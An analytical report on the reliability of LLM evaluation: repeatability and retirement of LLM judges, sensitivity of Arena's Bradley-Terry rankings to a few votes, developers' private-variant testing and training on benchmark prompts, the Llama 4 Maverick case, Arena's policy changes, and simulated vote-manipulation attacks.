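The cheapest judge tied for the highest kappa, so paying more didn't bring closer agreement with voters. Other judges can cost more than any in this table. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) spent about $33 on two small experiments that collected about 3,700 verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, or roughly $9 per 1,000 verdicts.

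New benchmarks are cheap to build. Li and colleagues estimated that Llama 3 70B could score all 200,000 candidate prompts for about $45, compared with $500 for GPT-4-Turbo.

The price of a paid human comparison depends mainly on how long it takes. If someone earning $20 an hour needs three minutes to read two answers and choose one, each comparison costs $1, or 4,000 times as much as a verdict from Gemma. The 4,600 votes needed to distinguish a 10-point lead from no lead would cost $4,600. Experts who check facts would be slower and more expensive.

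Arena avoids this expense because its voters are unpaid, but they do the same work. At three minutes each, the 1,000 votes that Arena requires before it lists a model take 50 hours of volunteers' time, and most models get far more. Arena is also unsuitable for quick checks because its policy requires developers to keep a listed model available for at least 30 days, and once the test of a public model has begun, nobody can pause it or withhold the score.

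### Why an unchanged judge changes its verdict

To make an LLM judge repeatable, evaluators usually pin it to one dated version and set its temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next token. In theory, the same input then always produces the same verdict.

In practice, a judge that runs on a company's servers often doesn't give the same verdict each time. The servers process many customers' requests together, and the changing mix can alter the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round the results, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one ranks first. The judge's explanation then diverges and may end in a different verdict. Ayyagari considers this the likely cause but didn't test it directly.

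### The same answers judged 17 times

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured the effect on 500 hard prompts from the second version of Arena-Hard-Auto, with GPT-4.1 mini as the tested model and o3-mini as the baseline. Yorke kept both models' answers fixed and had a pinned version of GPT-4.1 judge them at temperature zero.

The judge compared each pair of answers in both orders. Yorke converted each verdict to a number from −2, for a big win by the baseline, to +2, for a big win by the tested model, and averaged the two orders. A positive average counts as a win for the tested model, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie. The overall score is

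score = 50 + 25 × (mean of the averages over all prompts)

so 50 means that the two models are even.

Yorke tried eight judge setups, one for each combination of three choices. The judge used either Arena-Hard-Auto's criteria or criteria that put accuracy first. It either reasoned before its verdict or gave only the verdict label. Its instructions either described the task as coding assistance or didn't describe it. In October 2026 Yorke ran each setup twice on the same day and the default setup a third time, for 17 runs in total.

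| Judge setup | Average score | Outcomes that differ from the default setup | Outcomes that differ when the same setup runs again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | – | 21.2% |
| Coding description | 53.9 | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy first, coding description | 53.1 | 28.2% | 19.3% |
| Label only | 49.4 | 41.6% | 5.6% |
| Label only, coding description | 49.9 | 37.7% | 7.0% |
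| Accuracy first, label only | 49.5 | 46.6% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy first, label only, coding description | 49.7 | 44.3% | 3.4% |

Three runs of the default setup scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. The scores differed by only about one point, but on average 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between runs. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from a win for one model to a win for the other. The score stayed steady because the changes mostly cancelled out. For example, between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards the tested model and 49 towards the baseline.

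Most of the changes occurred when the two models were closely matched. Running the judge again changed the outcome 43.4% of the time on prompts where a separate run had rated the models exactly even, compared with about 5% where that run had given one model a large lead.

Even a one-point change in score matters on a crowded leaderboard. Yorke also scored the three default runs with Arena-Hard-Auto's own method and ranked GPT-4.1 mini against 27 models with published results. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th of 28, although its answers and the judge's instructions were identical each time.

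To isolate the effect of new instructions, Yorke took the share of outcomes that differed between two setups and subtracted the average share that changed when each setup was rerun. Putting accuracy first changed 6.7 percentage points more outcomes than reruns did, though the score barely changed. Asking for only a label changed 28.2 points more and lowered the score by 4.1.

The label-only setups were the most repeatable but not necessarily the best, since a judge that called every comparison a tie would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Without reasoning, the judge called a tie on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% in the default setup. The label-only instructions also dropped the steps in which the judge writes its own answer and looks for errors, so the missing explanation isn't the only possible cause of the difference. Across all 17 runs, only 26.4% of prompts kept the same outcome.

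### Replacing the judge

Yorke tested other judges in May 2026, running each once. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by only 0.18 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts, about twice as many as rerunning GPT-4.1 in August did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 4.0 points and changed 35.0% of outcomes. The software and settings also differed in these tests, and Gemini ran with its internal reasoning turned off, so the judge model may not account for the whole difference.

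Someone who only wants to know whether GPT-4.1 mini is about as good as o3-mini would get the same answer with either GPT-4.1 or Gemini as the judge. The individual verdicts matter more to a developer who uses them as training data or to find prompts on which a new version got worse. One prompt asked for a program and included three test examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three, while o3-mini's passed them all. The default judge still gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win in May, then reversed that verdict in August.

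The 21.2% figure is probably higher than most evaluators would see, because Yorke deliberately chose two models with nearly equal scores. Ayyagari tested ten models on three benchmarks with four judges, and ran each judge ten times on the same answers. On Arena-Hard-Auto, two runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons. The rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same benchmark and 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval. Because repeatability depends heavily on the judge, an evaluator can't assume that one judge's rate applies to another.

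With Gemini as the judge, the top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top three on Arena-Hard-Auto differed in at least half of all pairs of runs. Neither study covered WildBench, so it is unclear whether its checklists make verdicts more consistent.

### What repeated runs can and can't fix

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge. Five runs of 1,000 verdicts would cost less than $6 at JudgeArena's price for Gemini 3.1 Flash with Arena-Hard-Auto's instructions. Averaging the runs reduces the judge's random variation, but not the uncertainty from using only 500 prompts.

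Ayyagari resampled the prompts and the runs to measure the error from each separately. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs in a ranking of ten models on Arena-Hard-Auto were too close to separate with 95% confidence. Removing the judge's random variation from the calculation did not change that number. Evaluators therefore need more prompts to separate close models, and more runs if they rely on individual verdicts.

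Different judges can also produce different rankings, no matter how many times each is run. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating an older one from the same family. Twelve held in all ten runs with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them.

### When a company retires the judge

A WildBench score depends on the tasks, the model's answers, the judge's instructions and the judge itself, GPT-4-Turbo. Researchers can store the first three but not GPT-4-Turbo, because OpenAI has never released its weights. When a company retires a closed judge, outsiders can no longer repeat the grading to check an old score, or grade a new model on the same scale.

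Model retirement has already affected benchmarks. Lushtaku and colleagues note that OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, the original judge for m-Arena-Hard, which translates Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts into 23 languages. During Ayyagari's research on repeatability, the cloud platform withdrew an older Gemini Pro model, so Ayyagari had to abandon a planned comparison between two versions.

A new judge's grades can't be compared directly with the old judge's. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a set of MT-Bench answers an average grade of 9.58, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers 7.64. An evaluator who changes judges therefore has to grade every older model again. Regrading is cheap if someone saved the answers, but otherwise it may be impossible, because companies retire the tested models too.

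A hosted judge may also change while its name stays the same. Yorke's May and August runs used an undated name for GPT-4.1, so a model update could explain some of the disagreement between them. But overall scores can be reproduced quite well while a judge is still available. With Arena-Hard-Auto's own scoring method, Yorke's May run gave GPT-4.1 mini 48.0%, close to the published 48.6%.

Open-weight judges solve the problem of retirement because their developers release the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can keep a copy and run it years later. Gemma 4 31B is one such model, so in JudgeArena's tests an evaluator could have chosen an open judge without losing agreement with voters or paying more.

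A judge model with open weights may not give the same verdict every time. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that calculations on graphics processors can vary, and they ran most of their judges through a hosting service. Running the judge locally may help. Yorke cites a 2024 study by Kayla Schroeder and Zach Wood-Doughty that found no variation in open-weight judges run locally at temperature zero.

A stored judge is of little use without a record of how the evaluator used it. For each run, JudgeArena therefore saves the exact command, all settings including the defaults, the software versions and every verdict. It also stores a hash of the judge's instructions and of the list of selected prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if the text changes. Two researchers with different scores can compare hashes to see whether they used the same instructions and prompts.

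These records let anyone recalculate a score from the saved verdicts, even after the judge is no longer available. But no one can use a closed judge to grade new answers once it has been withdrawn. JudgeArena's scores also aren't comparable with those on a benchmark's original leaderboard, because JudgeArena gives its judges different instructions by default.

### What outsiders can repeat on Arena

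Anyone can use Arena's open-source ranking code to recalculate the scores for a released set of votes, with or without ties and style control. Unlike an LLM judge, this calculation gives the same ranking every time. But outsiders can't reproduce the live leaderboard, because Arena doesn't release all the votes.

Researchers can't rerun the battles either, because some of the models are no longer on Arena and the original visitors are gone. Each battle also ends with one vote from one person, and nobody asked the visitors to judge the same answers again, so Arena has no equivalent of Yorke's 21.2%. Researchers have instead changed the recorded votes to see how easily the ranking changes.

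### How few votes decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searches 57,477 votes released by Arena for the smallest set whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Removing two votes, or 0.003%, swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

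The two votes were unusual. In both, the second-placed model had lost to a much weaker one, once to Vicuna-13B, which ranked 43rd, and once to a model that ranked 45th. Such upsets have a large effect in the Bradley-Terry regression, where a vote's pull on a model's score is proportional to

actual result − predicted chance of winning

with a win counting as 1 and a loss as 0. If a model has a 90% chance of winning and loses, the difference is −0.9. If it loses to an equal, the difference is −0.5, and if it wins as expected against the weak opponent, it is only +0.1.

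Testing the removal of every possible set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. The recalculation confirms the changes they report, but the method can miss others. Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer, so leaderboard operators could easily publish the result with each update.

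This is a worst case, since two votes removed at random would almost never change the leader. Sports rankings can be sensitive too. Removing 17 results from a record of 109,892 professional basketball games changed the top team. The finding mostly shows that the leading models were almost tied, which confidence intervals are also meant to show.

### Crowds, experts and LLM judges compared

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, May 2026) extended the test by reversing and adding votes as well as removing them. Reversing votes is also a way to manipulate a ranking, but here it is a test of stability. The table shows how many changes it took to replace the top model.

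| | Crowd votes from Arena | LLM judge's verdicts from Arena | Expert votes on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total comparisons | 57,477 | 49,938 | 3,355 |
| Models | 64 | 64 | 6 |
| Removed | 5 | 9 | 92 |
| Reversed | 3 | 6 | 46 |
| Added | 9 | 21 or 22 | No change after adding 5% |

Their method needed to remove five of the crowd votes, while Huang and colleagues needed to remove only two, so these figures may not be the smallest possible. Reversing a vote has more effect than removing it because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other.

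The expert ranking looks far more stable, and both teams suggest that expert judgment is part of the reason. The number of models probably matters more. MT-Bench's data cover only six models, so the top two are less likely to be close than on a list of 64. Changing the leader on MT-Bench required removing 2.7% of the expert votes. When Huang and colleagues tested an LLM judge's verdicts, it required removing 1.7% of them on MT-Bench but only 0.02% on Arena's data. Stability therefore differed much more between the two datasets than between people and LLM judges. Huang and colleagues also found no consistent difference between the two kinds of judge.

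Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked of two neighbouring models had to overtake the other with no overlap between their confidence intervals. In the crowd votes, the 23rd model could pass the 22nd after two votes were removed and meet the stricter test after 19 were removed. Across all their datasets, the stricter test required about 13 times as many changes on average. The intervals are approximate, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but a few well-chosen changes to the votes could evidently produce a lead that looked statistically sound.

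Removing a whole model had wider effects. Removing the most influential model and its votes, 6.2% of the crowd data, changed the rank of 28 other models, one of them by ten places. On MT-Bench, removing the most influential model took away 30.3% of the votes but did not change the order of the others. Arena can limit such disruption by keeping a retired model's old votes in the regression.

Arena's current leaderboard has more than nine million votes, far more than these datasets, but a new model can reach first place with only a few thousand. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes and led Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points. At that vote count, removing one of Carbon's wins against an equally rated opponent would have lowered its score by roughly 0.085 points, so removing about 50 would have put Argon first.

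## How developers can raise their own models' scores

A developer can raise its model's rank on a crowded leaderboard without manipulating votes. It can test many unreleased versions under anonymous labels and publish only the one that scores best. It can train a model on the kind of prompts the test uses. It can also submit a version tuned to please voters and release a different one to the public. All three practices figured in a public dispute about Arena in 2025. Log-based benchmarks are mainly vulnerable to training on similar prompts, because their prompts are fixed and come from logs that developers also use for training.

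### Private variants on Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's open models seemed to get fewer battles than the leading commercial ones.

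To count private variants, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model's answers kept naming the same company, they attributed it to that company. The method is approximate, since those answers can be wrong. They found 27 variants from Meta, all in the month before the company released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for images. Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic labs had none that the researchers could find.

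Arena gave developers the results of these tests privately and listed only publicly available models, so a company could test 27 variants and publish only one score.

Arena rejected the charge that this was a secret privilege. It had published its rules for testing unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, counting image models, which was two or three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier text hadn't made this clear and that some small labs may not have known they could.

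### How much luck is worth

If a developer enters ten copies of one model, random error will make some copies score too high and others too low, and the highest score will almost always be too high.

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, to Arena without telling it that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

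Arena correctly replied that the 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlap. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which gives a margin of about 30 on the difference. But a developer who enters a model twice and keeps the better score still benefits from that noise. The 38-point gap between the two 32B versions is slightly larger than its margin of about 34, so voters probably did prefer one of them.

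The size of the advantage follows from the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a score and about half of the 95% margin. If a developer tests M equally good variants, then on average

excess of the best score = c_M × standard error

where c_M is the average value of the largest of M random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Variants tested | c_M | Excess with a 5-point standard error (about 3,000 votes) | Excess with an 8.7-point standard error (about 1,000 votes) |
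|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 points | 13 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 points | 19 points |

Using real voting data, Arena simulated many identical submissions and got the same figure, a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The assumed standard error is realistic, since Gemini 4 Carbon's was about 5 points in November 2026 with slightly more votes.

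Few users would notice an 11-point difference, but it could move a model around 20 places between 20th and 50th on the mid-November 2026 list, where scores are close together.

The excess also shrinks if Arena keeps collecting votes after the release. Suppose luck added 11 points over a variant's first 3,000 votes. If Arena pools old and new votes, 3,000 more would cut the excess to about 5.5 points, and 27,000 more would cut it to about 1. Discarding the votes from before the release would remove it at once.

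### How much real differences are worth

Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests a much larger gain, although the paper gives two figures that are hard to reconcile. In the main text, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, but in a summary of the same simulation, testing 10 variants raises it by about 100.

Arena objected that such a result depends on how much the researchers assume the variants differ. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena also complained that they had drawn scores from a bell curve instead of using the Bradley-Terry model. That complaint probably refers to an earlier draft, because the published paper describes simulated battles and Bradley-Terry scores. The first objection still holds. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires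 one of about 65. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the gain from 20 variants would be only 9 points.

A developer's variants aren't usually identical. One may be better at code and another more pleasant to read. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true scores and σ the standard error from limited votes. Then

lead of the best variant over the average = c_M × √(τ² + σ²)

share of that lead due to luck = σ² / (τ² + σ²)

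If the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points (τ) and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points (σ), the top-scoring variant is expected to score about 17 points above the average. About a fifth of that lead, 3.4 points, is luck and will disappear as new votes come in. The other 13.8 points reflect a real difference. In the simulation with 20 variants and a 50-point gain, luck would account for less than 4% of the gain if the standard error were 5 points.

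The 50-point and 11-point figures therefore measure different things. Arena is right that luck adds little and that the effect is temporary, but Singh and colleagues are also right that choosing among many variants can add much more than 11 points if the variants differ enough. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B are too few to show how much variants usually differ.

The remaining disagreement is about whether keeping the best variant is a problem. According to the technical note, helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. Users benefit if the company releases the model they like most, but the ranking is less fair if only some companies choose this way. Suppose company A's variants average 1200 points and company B's average 1210, with the same spread as before. A tests ten and releases the best, whose true score will be about 1214. B tests one and gets 1210. A ranks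 first, although B would have reached about 1224 if it had also tested ten. In a similar simulation, Singh and colleagues also found that the weaker model family could rank higher.

They suspect that the practice was common well before 2025. In November 2024, a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a new version of ChatGPT overtook it on the 20th, and another Gemini model retook the lead a day later. A company is unlikely to develop two leading models in a week unless it is testing several at once. This evidence is circumstantial, but private testing before a release has certainly become routine. OpenAI, for instance, tested GPT-5 on the site under the codename "summit", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

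### Who receives Arena's prompts

A company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers had to rely on public data or request a sample of up to 20% of the data involving their models. Testing private variants gives a developer more prompts as well as scores. When Cohere increased its variants from one to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

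Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of battles its models fought. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Another 41 models, which were fully open-source, received 8.9%.

Arena called the 8.8% figure for open models badly wrong and gave its own as 40.9%. Most of the disagreement is about definitions, because Arena counts open-weight models such as Llama as open, while the 8.8% covered only fully open-source models. The published paper's figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

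The shares differ partly because Arena shows some models more often. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of battles, while Reka's highest rate was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. That aim is reasonable, but the practice gives leading companies more data to improve their models.

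Retired models stop receiving prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena's public list of retired models had only 47 names. This affected about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. Retirement can also affect the ranking. In a simulation with four models, the researchers changed the mix of tasks halfway through and removed one model at the same time. The final order differed from the one produced when all four stayed, because the removed model's old results reflected tasks that had become less common. The win rates were invented, so the simulation shows that this error is possible but doesn't measure it on Arena.

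### Training on Arena's prompts

Developers can use one month's Arena prompts to help predict the next month's. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025, and found that about 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of December's prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. Few prompts repeat exactly, but a developer can also learn which subjects, languages and styles of request are becoming common.

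To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covered instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

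| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, and most of the improvement came from the first 30%. Singh and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate because they did not try to find the best mixture and some companies probably have five to ten times as much data.

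Arena objected that the experiment used Arena-Hard-Auto rather than Arena itself. GPT-4o chose the winners, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would have responded. Singh and colleagues relied on the benchmark's 98.6% agreement with Arena, but agreement across a wide range of models doesn't show that a gain from one kind of training would also appear in human votes. For example, GPT-4o may reward a style the model learned from Arena's conversations more than human voters would. The objection is sound, and the 112% gain shouldn't be read as an increase in Arena score. It is still strong evidence about Arena-Hard-Auto, which developers also use.

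Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model improved on the test but not in general. The data don't establish this, because practice at answering chat requests wouldn't be expected to teach a model many of the facts that MMLU tests. The model trained without Arena data may have been worse at ordinary conversation. A test on WildBench, whose prompts come from a different group of users, would have been more informative. The gain would have largely disappeared there if the model had only learned the habits of Arena's visitors, and persisted if the training had produced a better chatbot.

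Instead of training on the prompts directly, developers can use them to decide how much code or mathematics to include in training, or have another model write thousands of similar requests. Neither method would leave copies of test prompts in the training data, so a search for contamination would miss both.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said in an announcement that Willison reproduces that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on Arena. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The version that people could download was a different one.

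Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the version's answers were longer than usual, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison that Meta had misread its policy and should have been clearer about the customisation. Meta's announcement had called the version "experimental", so the company hadn't completely hidden the difference, but few readers would have guessed how much it mattered.

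When Arena then tested the released version, it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*. Luck in choosing among 27 variants would add only about 10 points at 3,000 votes, so it is very unlikely to explain such a large drop, and the tuning for voters is a much better explanation.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

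Tuning a chatbot for people's preferences isn't cheating in itself. Arena defended the practice in general when it replied to Singh and colleagues, and The Decoder quotes it as saying that if testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". If Meta had released its experimental version, the score would have fairly reflected how much voters liked it. The score was misleading because nobody could choose that model, and style control can't correct for that.

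### Arena's rules since 2025

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant it tests and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. They also asked for the same standards for retiring open and proprietary models, fairer sampling and a complete list of retired models.

LMArena (2025) issued a policy on 27 May 2025 that partly addressed these problems. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the site would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. The site would also keep a public list of retired models from 15 June. The policy set sampling weights, which determine how often models appear. A new model had a weight of 5 until it reached 3,000 votes and 1 after that, while models in the top ten had a weight of 3.

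By 30 April 2026, Arena's rules directly addressed the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before its model is publicly available elsewhere must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also announce that the release will follow within two weeks of the score. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

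The next version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules and also covers its newer tests of agents. It narrows the leaderboard to models that come from their original developer and are available worldwide. Under the April version, developers could also choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. This could have been an easy way to raise a score, as it was on AlpacaEval, but the option no longer appears in the later version.

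| Question | May 2025 policy | Latest 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| May a developer test several private variants? | Yes, if the site has capacity | Yes, if the site has capacity |
| When is a score provisional or preliminary? | After tests of more than ten variants in parallel | Whenever votes came from before the release |
| How many fresh votes remove the label? | 2,000 | "Enough" |
| Must a model scored before its release match the released one? | No explicit rule | Yes, with written confirmation |
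| Does the site publish the scores of unreleased variants? | No | No |
| Which voting data does the site release? | All votes behind the leaderboard, from July 2025 | A fraction of the data |

The label now applies no matter how few variants a developer tested. This is an improvement, because even the better of two scores is biased upwards. But "enough" fresh votes could mean almost any number, and readers can't work out how much of a score may be luck without knowing how many variants competed for the place. Arena could largely solve this problem by publishing the number of variants beside each new score, even if it kept their names and results private.

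The change in data release is a step backwards, because Arena promised in its 2025 policy to release all the votes and model names behind the public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce it. Arena also still shares conversations from private tests with the developers, with the stated aim of helping them improve their models. It therefore accepts that developers will train on its data, and companies that test more variants receive more of it.

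### Revenue from the companies it ranks

In September 2025 Arena began selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. Customers get detailed analysis of visitors' feedback, samples of the underlying data and guaranteed delivery dates. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, more than three times its December level. Customers pay based on usage, so the figure isn't guaranteed future income.

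TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* reports that companies on the leaderboard have also invested in Arena, and puts Arena's valuation at $1.7 billion. When LMArena announced its paid service in *AI Evaluations*, it promised to evaluate every model by the same method, regardless of its own commercial interests. It also offered flexible prices to nonprofit institutions and developers of open-weight models.

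The conflict of interest created by these payments is more likely to affect Arena's rules than its scores. The payments aren't evidence that Arena changes anyone's score, and its ranking code is public. Two reforms would make the leaderboard easier to trust, but the companies that pay for the service benefit from the present rules. A limit of three private variants would cost Arena money if customers pay for each evaluation and test unreleased models this way. Publishing the scores of failed variants would probably drive some customers away.

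### WildBench and training on WildChat

WildChat is popular as training data, so WildBench takes its tasks from WildChat conversations that were left out of the public release. This kept the tasks out of training data at first, but they are now public because other people need them to run WildBench. Any developer can train on them deliberately, and web scraping may add them to training data by accident.

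Seeing a WildBench task in advance is less useful than seeing an exam question with its answer. The request for a G20 essay has no correct answer to memorise, and the reply the WildChat user received came from an older OpenAI model, so imitating it might only make a newer model worse. A developer who wanted a higher score would do better to generate many answers to each task, have an LLM judge grade them against the checklist and train the model on the best ones. The model would learn to write answers that the judge grades highly on those 1,024 tasks, and there would be no copied text to detect.

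Withholding the tasks also doesn't prevent training on similar requests. WildChat's public conversations come from the same two chatbots and the same period as the withheld tasks, so they are close to ideal training data. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much such training helps. It used WildFeedback, a set of WildChat conversations that GPT-4 had labelled for user satisfaction. Users seemed dissatisfied in 12% of the conversations and satisfied in 5%.

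The DRIFT method treats a reply that a user complained about as the worse answer. The model being trained is then given the complaint and writes a new reply, which becomes the better answer. Training makes the model more likely to produce the better kind of answer than the worse kind. The table compares DRIFT with two other methods after two rounds of training on about 4,000 examples each.

| Training on WildChat-based data | WildBench score, Qwen2.5 7B | WildBench score, Qwen2.5 14B |
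|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| DRIFT | 51.1 | 57.6 |
| IterDPO, which uses the model's own replies as both the better and the worse answer | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| SPIN, which uses replies that satisfied users as the better answer | 37.9 | 44.0 |

On this data, DRIFT raised the smaller model's score by at most 3.0 points and the larger one's by at most 3.3. If Wang and colleagues used WildBench's usual scale, 3 points correspond to only 0.15 on the judge's 1-to-10 scale. SPIN lowered both scores by more than 10 points. Training on WildChat's requests clearly isn't enough to raise a WildBench score, and an unsuitable training method can lower the score far more than DRIFT raised it.

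The gains probably have little to do with WildChat. DRIFT's largest improvement for the 14B model, about 4.2 points (7.6% in relative terms), came from training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset whose answers GPT-4 had scored. The models trained on WildChat's data also improved on AlpacaEval, whose instructions come from elsewhere. The smaller model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. If the models had mainly learned the peculiarities of WildChat's users, their scores should have risen more on WildBench than on other tests.

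The experiment measures the effect of training on similar conversations. Its data was supposed to exclude the test tasks, so it can't show how much a model would gain from training on the 1,024 tasks themselves. An evaluator could check for such training directly by comparing a model's score on the published tasks with its score on new ones from the same source. If the model's score dropped much more on the new tasks than its rivals' scores did, it had probably trained on the published ones. WildChat's creators withheld far more conversations than WildBench used, so more than 13,000 should be left to draw new tasks from. But the later, larger WildChat release covers the same months, so the evaluator would first have to make sure it doesn't include those conversations.

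## Manipulated votes, prompts and answers

A developer who tests many private variants on Arena still depends on honest votes, but someone willing to cheat can cast dishonest ones, flood the site with prompts that suit one model, or enter extra models that make a favourite look better. Automated benchmarks have no voters, so a cheat has to manipulate the automated judge instead. Researchers have shown that all of these attacks can work, but they have tested the attacks on Arena only in simulations.

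### Three attacks on a Bradley-Terry ranking

In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues simulated three attacks on the public release of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they looked for the biggest rise in rank an attacker could achieve with up to 10,000 votes, up to 10,000 prompts, or ten added copies of another model.

| Attack | Largest gain | How other models did |
|---|---|---|
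| Dishonest votes, recalculating the best choice each time | 20 places | 23 models gained more than 10 places |
| Dishonest votes, following a simple rule | 15 places | 21 models gained more than 10 places |
| Prompts that favour the model | 15 places | Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with prompts in Croatian |
| Added copies of another model | 15 places | Gains of 1 to 7 places were typical |
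| Copies and prompts together | 45 places | Nine models gained more than 10 places |

The obvious way to cheat is to vote for a favourite model whenever it appears, but votes in other battles can also help it, because the regression uses every vote to estimate every score. Suppose model A has won 60 of its 100 battles against a weak model, C, and model B has won 62 of its 100 against C. There have been no battles between A and B. On Arena's scale, B is 85 points above C and A is 70 points above C, so B ranks first. A cheat then votes for C in four new battles against B. B's record falls to 62 wins in 104, which puts it 68 points above C, so A now ranks first. On a real leaderboard, each model has been compared with many others, so four votes would have a much smaller effect.

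Voters can also raise a model's rank while voting honestly. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, a group of people can write all their prompts in Hungarian and vote for whichever answer they prefer. The model gains because a larger share of the votes now comes from prompts it handles unusually well. In the simulation, Hungarian prompts moved Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. Models also gained up to 14 places when Fleisig and colleagues chose prompts by whether they involved complexity, creativity, specialist knowledge or mathematics, rather than by language.

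Such an attack is hard to distinguish from many users' independent interest in the same topic or question. In voting data from April to July 2025, Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of prompts concerned programming and that visitors had asked 205 times how many r's are in "strawberry", patterns that could have arisen without any coordination. Prompts chosen by attackers can also distort any benchmark that researchers later build from Arena's logs. The first version of Arena-Hard-Auto would have been fairly safe, because it used only English prompts and no more than two per topic.

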